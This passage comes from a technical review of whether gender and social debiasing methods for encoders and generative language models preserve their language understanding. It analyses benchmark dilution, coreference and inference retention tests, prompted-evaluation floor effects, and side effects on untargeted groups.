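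SST-2 under CDA fits the dilution formula well. The 187 sentences with female words make up 21% of the set and lost 0.81 points, which contributes −0.17 to the total. The total fell by only 0.11, so the other sentences must have gained slightly, and the whole loss comes from those 187. However, 0.81 points on 187 sentences is only about one and a half answers.

In a second experiment, Kaneko and colleagues varied the strength of the debiasing by swapping the gendered pronouns in a share r of the instances, raising r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained a model at each step for QQP, MNLI and QNLI. In a separate test on inference sentences, bias fell as r rose. On all three tasks, the losses on items with female, male and occupation words grew with r. The overall loss went up and down on QQP and MNLI, but on QNLI it behaved more like the losses on the subsets. They attribute this to QNLI's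 larger share of gendered items.

This design is stronger than a single before-and-after comparison, because chance is unlikely to produce a loss that keeps growing as r increases. But a larger r also puts more badly swapped sentences into the training data. Swapping the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the loss comes from faulty text in general.

### Why the exact numbers are doubtful

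Kaneko and colleagues debiased the model during task training. With CDA, for example, they added the swapped copies to the task's training set. Their results therefore don't show what happens when someone debiases an encoder before others fine-tune it, which is the case most preservation checks address.

Swapping words in task data can also make the labels wrong. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", and in an example from *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), a rule-based tool turns "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". On CoLA, such a copy would keep the label "grammatical", so the model would learn to label some ungrammatical sentences as grammatical. That might explain why CoLA's items with female words had the largest loss in the table.

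Pronoun errors from word lists probably don't explain the whole drop in CoLA. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* replaces word lists with a model trained on nearly 100,000 human rewrites, which handles pronouns better. Fine-tuning on text rewritten by that model still lowered CoLA by 1.0 to 1.7 points in four comparisons on versions of RoBERTa, about the same as the 1.36-point drop for CDA on BERT.

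Some of the word counts are also hard to believe. Kaneko and colleagues report male words in all 71 WNLI items, 98% of QNLI items and 79% of SST-2 items, but SST-2 consists of film reviews, and WNLI of pronoun puzzles that are often about objects. The most likely explanation is that their program searched for strings of letters instead of whole words, though the paper does not say so. "He" occurs inside "the" and "when", and "man" inside "many". The female counts may also be too high, because "her" occurs inside "there".

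*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* reports how often a classifier changes its prediction when a rewriting model alters a word for gender, race or age. All eight percentages for SST-2 are multiples of 1/196, so the rewriting model apparently altered about 196 of the 872 sentences. Kaneko and colleagues find male words in 691 of them. The paper also leaves out several GLUE tasks because too few of their examples could be altered. The three missing from its results are MNLI, MRPC and WNLI, yet Kaneko and colleagues find male words in at least 90% of the items in each.

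If the "male" group contains nearly all the items, its score can hardly differ from the total. The second experiment's MNLI result is therefore puzzling, because the loss on items with male words grew with r while the total went up and down, even though those items are 90% of the set.

Some of the published changes are also difficult to produce from the stated number of items:

- One WNLI item is worth 1.41 points, so a single run can't produce the −1.52 reported for Context-Debias. A mean over several runs could, but the paper gives no number of runs.
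- Only six WNLI items contain occupation words, so one answer is worth 16.7 points. If both models had the same number of runs, getting CDA's −2.71 would take at least 37 runs of each.
- Context-Debias raised QNLI by 0.25 points overall but lowered it by 0.06 on the 5,371 items with male words. By the dilution formula, the other 92 items must have gained about 18 points. BERT gets about nine in ten QNLI items right, which leaves room for a gain of only about 10.

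Some results do not fit the main pattern. With CDA, the RTE score fell by 1.02 points on items with male words and 1.13 on items with occupation words, both less than the 1.16-point drop on the whole set.

The general conclusion is still believable, because damage concentrated in some items must look smaller in an average over all of them, and the items with female words did worse in every comparison. The sizes of the losses are not reliable enough to use as estimates. The study is worth repeating with whole-word matching, an encoder debiased before task training, and a stated number of seeds.

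### Coreference as a more sensitive task

Splitting GLUE can't help with abilities that GLUE hardly tests. For gender debiasing, the obvious example is coreference, which means working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. The only GLUE task that tests it is WNLI, which is too small and oddly built to be informative. None of the seven SentEval tasks that debiasing papers report tests coreference.

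He et al. included coreference in their comparison of MABEL with earlier methods. They trained each encoder on OntoNotes, a large collection of texts in which annotators marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. They tested the trained models on WinoBias, whose sentences link a pronoun to one of two occupations. The correct link agrees with a gender stereotype in half the sentences and contradicts one in the other half.

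In WinoBias's Type 1 sentences, the reader needs to understand the situation to tell whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter thanked the secretary because she had found the invoice". In Type 2 sentences, grammar is enough, as in "The carpenter met the secretary and gave her the invoice". (He et al. describe the types the other way round, but every model scores much higher on Type 2.) All scores in the table are F1.

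| Model | OntoNotes | Type 1, stereotypical | Type 1, anti-stereotypical | Type 2, stereotypical | Type 2, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.5 | 86.6 | 54.0 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| Sent-Debias | 72.4 | 85.1 | 54.1 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Context-Debias | 73.2 | 85.5 | 59.4 | 93.2 | 83.6 |
| FairFil | 71.8 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| MABEL | 73.5 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 96.2 | 92.8 |

Comparing scores on the paired sentences can separate a loss of bias from a loss of ability. A model that stops relying on stereotypes should improve on anti-stereotypical sentences and may do slightly worse on stereotypical ones, because stereotypes gave the right answer there. Context-Debias shows that pattern. A model that has become worse at coreference should do worse on both. FairFil does so on Type 2, losing 3.3 points on stereotypical sentences and 4.8 on anti-stereotypical ones, even though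 grammar alone gives the answer. Its GLUE average fell by only 0.9 points, and its SST-2 score didn't fall.

He and colleagues call the OntoNotes scores very similar, which is fair for MABEL and Context-Debias but less so for FairFil, which lost 1.7 points. OntoNotes isn't always more sensitive than GLUE, since Sent-Debias and Context-Debias lost less on it than on their GLUE averages. This may be partly because many coreference links in ordinary text concern companies, places and events rather than men and women, which dilutes the effect of debiasing. In WinoBias, by contrast, every sentence has a gendered pronoun.

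### When gender is the right answer

Debiasing should remove an encoder's assumption that a nurse is a woman while preserving the information that a matriarch is one and the connection between "pregnant" and "mother". Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) show in *OSCaR* how easily a method can remove valid gender information along with the bias. They trained an inference model on GloVe's static word vectors and tested whether it would predict that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". The model gave the correct answer, "implies", a probability of 97%. After they projected out the gender direction, that probability fell to 16%, and the model predicted "neither" instead.

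The Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) measures this. It fills templates with gendered words, verbs and objects to make about 47,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first ("The lady bought a bagel", "The woman bought a bagel") and about 47,000 in which it contradicts the first. It leaves out pairs where the inference works in only one direction, such as "mother" and "woman", because a woman isn't necessarily a mother.

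The paper's own method, OSCaR, rotates the occupation direction until it is at right angles to the gender direction, rather than deleting the gender direction. It rotates other vectors by smaller amounts depending on where they lie between the two. The table compares OSCaR with three projection methods on GloVe. The bias column gives the share of pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel" that the model correctly classifies as neutral.

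| Method | Bias test, correctly neutral (%) | Ordinary SNLI test (F1) | SIRT, follows (%) | SIRT, contradicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| Linear projection | 39.7 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| Hard Debiasing | 32.7 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 75.2 |
| INLP | 53.9 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

Linear projection lowered the score on SNLI's ordinary test set by 0.2 points and the scores on the two halves of SIRT by 10.2 and 17.5 points. If SNLI's gender-dependent items lost as much as those in SIRT and nothing else changed, they would make up only about 1.4% of the test set. INLP removed the most bias but also the most legitimate knowledge, and even OSCaR lost 12.9 points on contradictions.

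The losses mostly disappeared with RoBERTa. Dev and colleagues changed only its input word vectors and then fine-tuned the whole model. Linear projection left both SIRT scores slightly higher than before. Either the later layers still held the information, or fine-tuning on SNLI restored it. SIRT would be a harder test for a frozen encoder, or for one with a projection on its output.

Text generators need factual gender too. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, give the example of a chatbot that should keep using the pronouns a user has asked for. They measure how strongly a model relies on each kind of cue by fitting

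P(he) − P(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

to its predictions after prompts about different people. Here x_s is how strongly human raters associate the word with men or women by stereotype, x_f is how strongly its meaning fixes the gender, and b is the model's general preference for "he". Ideally, debiasing brings a_s to zero and leaves a_f alone. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, their earlier method, DAMA, lowered a_s from 0.234 to 0.144 but also lowered a_f from 0.311 to 0.205, so it removed about a third of the factual signal along with the stereotypes. The model's scores on two sets of school science questions changed by less than half a point.

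Their newer method, 2DAMA, is designed to preserve the factual signal. It preserved more of it than DAMA did on the 13-billion-parameter model, where a_f was 0.322 originally, 0.160 with DAMA and 0.206 with 2DAMA. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a_f was 0.187 with 2DAMA, lower than with DAMA.

### Other languages, other groups and longer texts

Losing factual gender information would matter more in languages that mark gender throughout a sentence. In German, a male doctor is "der Arzt" and a female doctor "die Ärztin", so a translator working from English has to find the doctor's gender in the context, even when the English wording doesn't express it. Debiasing that weakens this ability could produce wrong articles and word endings across a whole text. GLUE and SentEval are entirely in English, where gender seldom affects the form of words other than pronouns and a limited set of nouns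 such as "waitress".

Dilution is probably worse for attributes other than gender. In the human rewrites collected for *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, 70% of the changes concern gender and about 15% each concern race and age, because English pronouns mark gender and are very common. Fewer benchmark items will therefore involve race than gender, and those that do are harder to find automatically, because matching on a word list doesn't distinguish "black" describing a person from "black" describing a chess piece.

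The benchmarks also consist of single sentences and short sentence pairs. In a longer document, the encoder may have to connect "she" to someone named several paragraphs earlier, when the text has mentioned other women since. An encoder with weakened gender information could still handle short sentence pairs but fail to make that connection.

### Shortcuts that keep scores up

Debiasing can damage an ability that a benchmark item tests without lowering the score, if the model can get the item right another way. Inference datasets have many such shortcuts, called annotation artefacts, like the frequent "not" in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair gets about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI right, where guessing would get about a third. An encoder could lose much of its ability to compare two sentences and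 still get those items right.

Word overlap between the two sentences is another shortcut. In MNLI, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually follows from it. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS from pairs where this rule fails. For example, "The lawyer thanked the nurse" doesn't imply "The nurse thanked the lawyer". BERT models with good MNLI scores got most such pairs wrong, so a good MNLI score is weak evidence that an encoder tracks who did what to whom.

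Shortcuts further dilute the effect of the damage on the total score. If 5% of items involve the damaged ability but the model can answer half of those by a shortcut, only 2.5% can show the damage. A 10-point loss on that 2.5% then lowers the total by 0.25 points instead of 0.5.

### Targeted test sets

*DiFair*, a dataset that Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) built from Wikipedia and Reddit, directly tests whether an encoder favours one gender only when the context calls for it. It has 984 sentences whose context determines the gender of a hidden word and 1,522 whose context doesn't. Two annotators labelled every sentence, and the dataset keeps only those on which they agreed. For each sentence, the test measures the gap in probability between the most likely male word and the most likely female word. The gender-specific score is the average gap on the first group, and the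 gender-neutral score is 1 minus the average gap on the second. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't score well by ignoring gender altogether.

| BERT-base | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ADELE | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Context-Debias | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
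| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

On DiFair, Auto-Debias lost three quarters of its gender-specific score, though its GLUE average without WNLI was within about 0.1 points of BERT's in the comparison by Lan and colleagues. CDA barely changed BERT's GLUE average in the survey by Meade and colleagues but lost 24 points on DiFair. The DiFair and GLUE results come from separately trained copies of the models, and DiFair tests word prediction before any fine-tuning, so its scores don't show that a fine-tuned model would have the same problem.

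The gender-specific score is also flawed because it measures the size of the gap between the two genders' probabilities but ignores its direction, so a model that gave the wrong gender a high probability would score well. The score also falls when a model becomes less confident but still gives the right word the higher probability. Zakizadeh and colleagues think lower confidence explains the debiased models' results. Counting how often the right gender gets the higher probability would distinguish a less confident model from one that can no longer identify the right gender.

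Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, do count this, for text generators. They use the same templates for both kinds of knowledge. "The sister is nice, isn't" should lead to "she", whereas "The nurse is nice, isn't" suggests "she" only by stereotype. They switched off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer on factual items also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. StereoSet didn't show a significant change, but it was a weak test, with only 104 usable items.

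For an encoder, a good targeted set would combine these ideas in groups of closely matched items. An inference version might look like this:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duchess opened the gate. | A woman opened the gate. | Follows | The encoder has lost factual gender |
| The plumber opened the gate. | A man opened the gate. | Neither | It relies on a stereotype |
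| The plumber opened the gate. | Someone opened the gate. | Follows | The damage isn't specific to gender |
| The duchess thanked the plumber. | The plumber thanked the duchess. | Neither | It relies on shared words |

The test words should be different from those used for debiasing, or the test will measure only whether the method protected the words on its own list. Dev and colleagues point out that Hard Debiasing and INLP may have benefited from this overlap in their experiments. The test set also needs many different words, not just many sentences. SIRT's 47,000 "follows" pairs use only 12 subjects in their first sentences, so one badly handled word can change the score by several points, no matter how many objects the templates pair it with.

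If the items are independent and the models disagree on 10% of them, about 2,000 items of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. That is twice the number of gender-specific sentences in DiFair, but still small compared with MNLI.

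## Applying the check to generative language models

People mostly use generative models such as Llama by prompting them, without training them for each task. A preservation check can also use prompts, with the researcher putting each test item into a prompt and scoring the answer before and after debiasing. This ought to be a stricter test than fine-tuned GLUE, because there is no task training that could repair damage from debiasing before the model is scored. However, the score also depends on the wording of the prompt and on which answer the model tends to favour. Either can hide a loss of understanding or produce a gain unrelated to it.

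### How a favoured answer changes the score

Researchers often run these checks with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source collection of benchmark tasks. For a classification task, the program compares how probable the model finds each possible label after the prompt and takes the most probable one as the answer. With the labels "yes" and "no", the comparison can be written as

log P(yes | prompt) − log P(no | prompt) = s + b

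where s depends on the test item and b is the model's general preference for "yes" after prompts of this form. The model answers "yes" when the sum is positive.

Suppose s is +1 for every item whose correct answer is "yes" and −1 for every other item, so the model distinguishes them perfectly. If b is 1.5, the sums are 2.5 and 0.5, so the model answers "yes" every time and gets 50% on a balanced test. If debiasing lowers b to 0.5, the sums become 1.5 and −0.5 and accuracy rises to 100%, although s hasn't changed. If debiasing instead removes the distinction by making s 0 for every item, accuracy stays at 50% and the check does not detect the damage.

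Fine-tuning largely removes this problem because it adjusts b along with everything else. With prompting, the wording matters too. Asking whether a sentence "makes sense", for example, is a poor test of whether a model can judge grammar.

### GLUE scores with little room to fall

Shrestha and Srinivasan ran GLUE this way on the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The table shows their results for the larger model next to the paper's results for fine-tuned BERT-base. The third column is the best score a program could get by giving the same answer to every item, calculated from the share of each label in the development sets.

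| Task | Metric | Same answer every time | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | BERT-base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 0 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| MRPC | F1 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 88 |
| QQP | F1 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 88 |
| QNLI | Accuracy | 51 | 51 | 51 | 91 |
| MNLI (one half) | Accuracy | 35 | 52 | 53 | 84 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 53 | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 51 | 88 | 88 | 93 |

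On CoLA, MRPC, QQP and QNLI, Llama did about as well as a program that ignores the input, so its stable scores on those tasks are almost no evidence that bias mitigation preserved language understanding. Llama scored 52% on MNLI, which is well above chance because the task has three labels. It also did better than BERT on RTE. The useful evidence in this GLUE run comes from MNLI, RTE and SST-2, though RTE has only 277 items.

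An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be so much less capable than BERT of judging grammar and paraphrase. More probably, the prompts failed to elicit that ability. A few solved examples in each prompt might help. Researchers could also use a score that ignores b, such as how often a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher value of s + b than a randomly chosen "no" item. In the invented example above, that score would be 100% for both values of b and would drop to 50% when debiasing removed the distinction.

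### A male-biased model that gains on GLUE

GRADIEND's results offer a good test of how far to trust these scores. Besides their debiased models, Drechsel and Herbold deliberately built male-biased and female-biased ones, using the same kind of weight edit. In the male-biased version of Llama 3.2 3B, the average probability of a man's name in their test sentences rose from 16% to 27%, while the probability of a woman's name fell from 11% to 4%. Across all seven base models, the male-biased variants gained an average of 0.94 points on GLUE, more than any of the debiasing methods applied to all seven, although there is no obvious reason why this bias should help a model recognise paraphrases.

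That average mixes results from two kinds of test. Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned five of the models on each task, but prompted the other two (Llama 3.2 3B and its Instruct version) without solved examples. They used an adapted version of the Harness and left out STS-B, which asks for a number instead of a label.

The published averages imply that the two Llama models scored about 47.5 on GLUE before any edit, compared with 77.2 for the five fine-tuned models. On StereoSet's language modelling score, the Llama models did better, at about 92.3 compared with 85.5. A program that gave one constant answer on each of the eight remaining GLUE tasks would average about 49 with the best answers, slightly more than Llama, and about 32 with the worst. A model with no language understanding could therefore gain or lose up to 16 points by changing the label it always outputs for each task.

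A gain of 0.94 points averaged over seven models is 6.6 points in total, so a change of label preference in one Llama model could account for all of it. The male-biased variants also lost 0.35 points on SuperGLUE, which casts doubt on better general understanding as the explanation, since that should have helped on both benchmarks.

The bootstrap intervals also suggest that some of the models ignored the input. In at least one evaluation, the margin of error for CoLA was 0.00, so resampling the test sentences barely changed the score. The most likely explanation is that the model gave every sentence the same label, which would make its Matthews correlation 0 on any sample.

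### Broader tests of general ability

Researchers now often add benchmarks designed for generative models. Shrestha and Srinivasan used several:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Guessing | 8B, before | 8B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 66 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four continuations | 25 | 59 | 59 | 52 | 53 |
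| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | About 0 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 |

These scores are well above chance, so a large loss would have been visible. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the scores fell by a point for the 8B model and rose by a point for the 3B model. Perplexity did worsen slightly. On Wikipedia text it rose by 1.3% for the 8B model and 3.0% for the 3B model, and on a set of passages with gendered pronouns it rose by 4.2% and 6.1%, respectively.

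This is fairly good evidence that the procedure did little harm, but the procedure was narrow. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) on short template sentences about relatives and their jobs. They trained both Llama models only towards the real gender ratios because, by their measure, the models already treated men and women almost equally across professions. The results don't show how much language understanding a strongly biased generator would lose if it were trained towards equality.

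Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, attempted something closer to that. Their method, BiasUnlearn, also trains LoRA matrices, and it minimises

L = 0.4 × L(forget) + 0.4 × L(retain) + 0.2 × L(KL)

The first term lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences, the second trains the model on anti-stereotypical ones, and the third penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. The method also mixes some anti-stereotypical sentences into the set to be forgotten, and swaps the two sets if the bias reverses. On Llama 3 8B, the stereotype score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, close to the ideal of 50.

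The last two terms do a great deal to preserve language modelling ability. After 1,000 training steps on GPT-2 Large, the full method had a language modelling score of 93.0. Without the third term the score was 88.2, and without the second it was 57.7, not far above chance.

Liu and colleagues then tested Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on other tasks. Classification scores are F1, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews, and FLUTE tests figurative language.

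| Task | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| MRPC | 73 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| CoLA | 74 | 74 | 74 | 72 |
| RTE | 23 | 24 | 22 | 27 |
| Amazon | 91 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| FLUTE | 85 | 86 | 41 | 38 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.60 | 6.49 | 7.83 | 7.68 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that BiasUnlearn preserves the models' capabilities. The results are compatible with that but don't rule out a moderate loss, because each classification score comes from only 200 items. If the original and debiased models disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 2.2 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

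The RTE scores are again too low to measure understanding reliably. Always answering "follows" would give an ordinary F1 of about 69, so scores of 22 and 23 suggest that the models strongly favoured the other label or gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't use. Llama's 5-point gain on RTE, the largest change in the table, therefore probably doesn't reflect better reasoning.

MT-Bench is the only one of these tasks that tests full written answers. The model answers over several turns of conversation, on subjects such as coding and the humanities, and another model (here Llama 3 70B) grades the answers. A debiased model that picks the right label but writes confused paragraphs should lose points. BiasUnlearn lowered the grades by 0.11 and 0.15. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the LoRA matrices on the base model and moved them to the Instruct version, and Mistral's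 grade rose by 0.16. Changes this small may be noise, which repeated runs could have measured.

### Steering strength and the cost to Llama and Qwen

Some methods leave a generative model's weights alone and alter its internal vectors as it runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, did this with Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). They mostly targeted cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, but one of their four families of bias is social stereotyping. For each family, they averaged the difference between the model's vectors under prompts that encourage the bias and prompts that discourage it. They then subtracted this direction v from the vectors at one layer:

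h' = h − αv

A larger α means stronger steering. They checked general ability on 25 benchmarks, including medical questions, reasoning, mathematics and code. The table gives the average change in points.

| Bias family | Llama, α | Llama, change | Qwen, α | Qwen, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.1 | +0.07 | 2.2 | −18.96 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | +0.26 | 1.8 | −10.80 |
| Social | 0.1 | −0.85 | 0.1 | −0.34 |
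| Response (such as picking the first option) | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | −1.06 |

Huang and colleagues report that Qwen lost 7.7 points more than Llama on average. That comparison is misleading because Qwen's two large losses are also the only two cases with strong steering. At an α of 0.1, both models lost about a point or less.

The Llama result also doesn't support the paper's main claim that bias fell by 26 to 32% with capability preserved. Reducing Llama's bias that much took an α between 1.6 and 3.0, at least 16 times the 0.1 used in the capability check. At 0.1, Llama's bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09, from about 0.5. The 25 benchmarks therefore don't measure Llama's capability when the bias reduction is large. An early test on simple factual questions is discouraging, since accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at an α of only 0.5.

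Testing on 25 benchmarks also doesn't remove the floor problem. Both models scored 0% on QuALITY, a reading test, before any steering, so the test could not show a loss. Llama scored 0.5% on Winogrande and 3% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. Huang and colleagues suspect the prompts or answer formats. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, Qwen started at 1.5% and gained 21 points on average under steering, probably because it formatted its answers differently. Without BBH, Qwen's average over the four families would fall from −7.8 to −9.0.

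Random directions reduced the bias scores about as much as the learned ones, with no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons at an α of 1.5. Much of the bias reduction may therefore come from disrupting the model in general, which makes an ability check at full strength more important.

### Costs for groups the method didn't target

A debiased generator can keep its general ability and still treat some groups worse than before. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested for this in ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They applied four debiasing methods to each model, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in separate experiments. One method projects out a bias direction in a single layer, and another does so in the last five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the weights, and the fourth method adds an instruction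 to avoid stereotypes. The researchers scored every resulting model on all four categories of StereoSet, which gave 640 scores from 160 experiments.

ICAT, which combines the stereotype and language modelling scores, improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6% of experiments. On the other categories, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases, or about 151 of 480. If debiasing had no effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level would produce about 12 such cases. Methods aimed at race lowered ICAT by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on profession.

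More stereotyping also lowers ICAT, so the language modelling score is better evidence of lost ability. That score fell on average in seven of the ten models. In one BiasEdit experiment, it dropped by more than 20%. The same experiment was among the three cases where stereotyping of an untargeted group decreased the most, so someone who measured only stereotyping would have counted it as a success.

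The results for religion are the least certain. Chand and colleagues found both the best and worst side effects in this category, and suggest that models' representations of religion are entangled with those of the other categories. But the test has only 78 items about religion, compared with 976 about race, so one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of items may have exaggerated the effect.

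### Why one model or one benchmark isn't enough

A method can harm language modelling much more in one model than in another. Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with several earlier methods, and the table shows how four of the methods changed StereoSet's language modelling score. The paper appears to have swapped the changes for Mistral and Llama. They fit its ICAT scores much better the other way round, so the table swaps them back.

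| Method | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | +2.98 | +3.55 | +4.32 | +1.69 |
| Self-Debias | −3.27 | −3.27 | −35.82 | −32.97 |
| BiasEdit | −2.63 | −3.13 | −26.07 | −13.56 |
| BiasUnlearn | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.40 | −1.42 |

Self-Debias and BiasEdit each lowered GPT-2's score by about 3 points, but results from GPT-2 alone would understate the damage they can do to other models. Self-Debias lowered Mistral's score to 56, close to random choice. Model size doesn't reliably predict the damage. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more, but here BiasEdit did far more harm to the larger ones.

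CDA's gains show that the choice of benchmark also matters. Liu and colleagues trained their version of CDA on anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet, then measured language modelling on other StereoSet items. They interpret the higher scores as overfitting. This seems right, since a model can learn what StereoSet's meaningful sentences look like without getting better at language. BiasUnlearn also trains on StereoSet, so its small changes on that benchmark are weaker evidence of preserved language ability than its MT-Bench grades.

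For a prompted model, a researcher should first run the original model to find the benchmarks where it scores well above what it would get by always giving the same answer, since only those can reveal a loss. The researcher should then test the debiased model on the same benchmarks, using the debiasing strength that produced the reported bias reduction, and count how often each model gives each label. If both accuracy and the label counts change, a shift in label preference is a likely cause of the change in accuracy.
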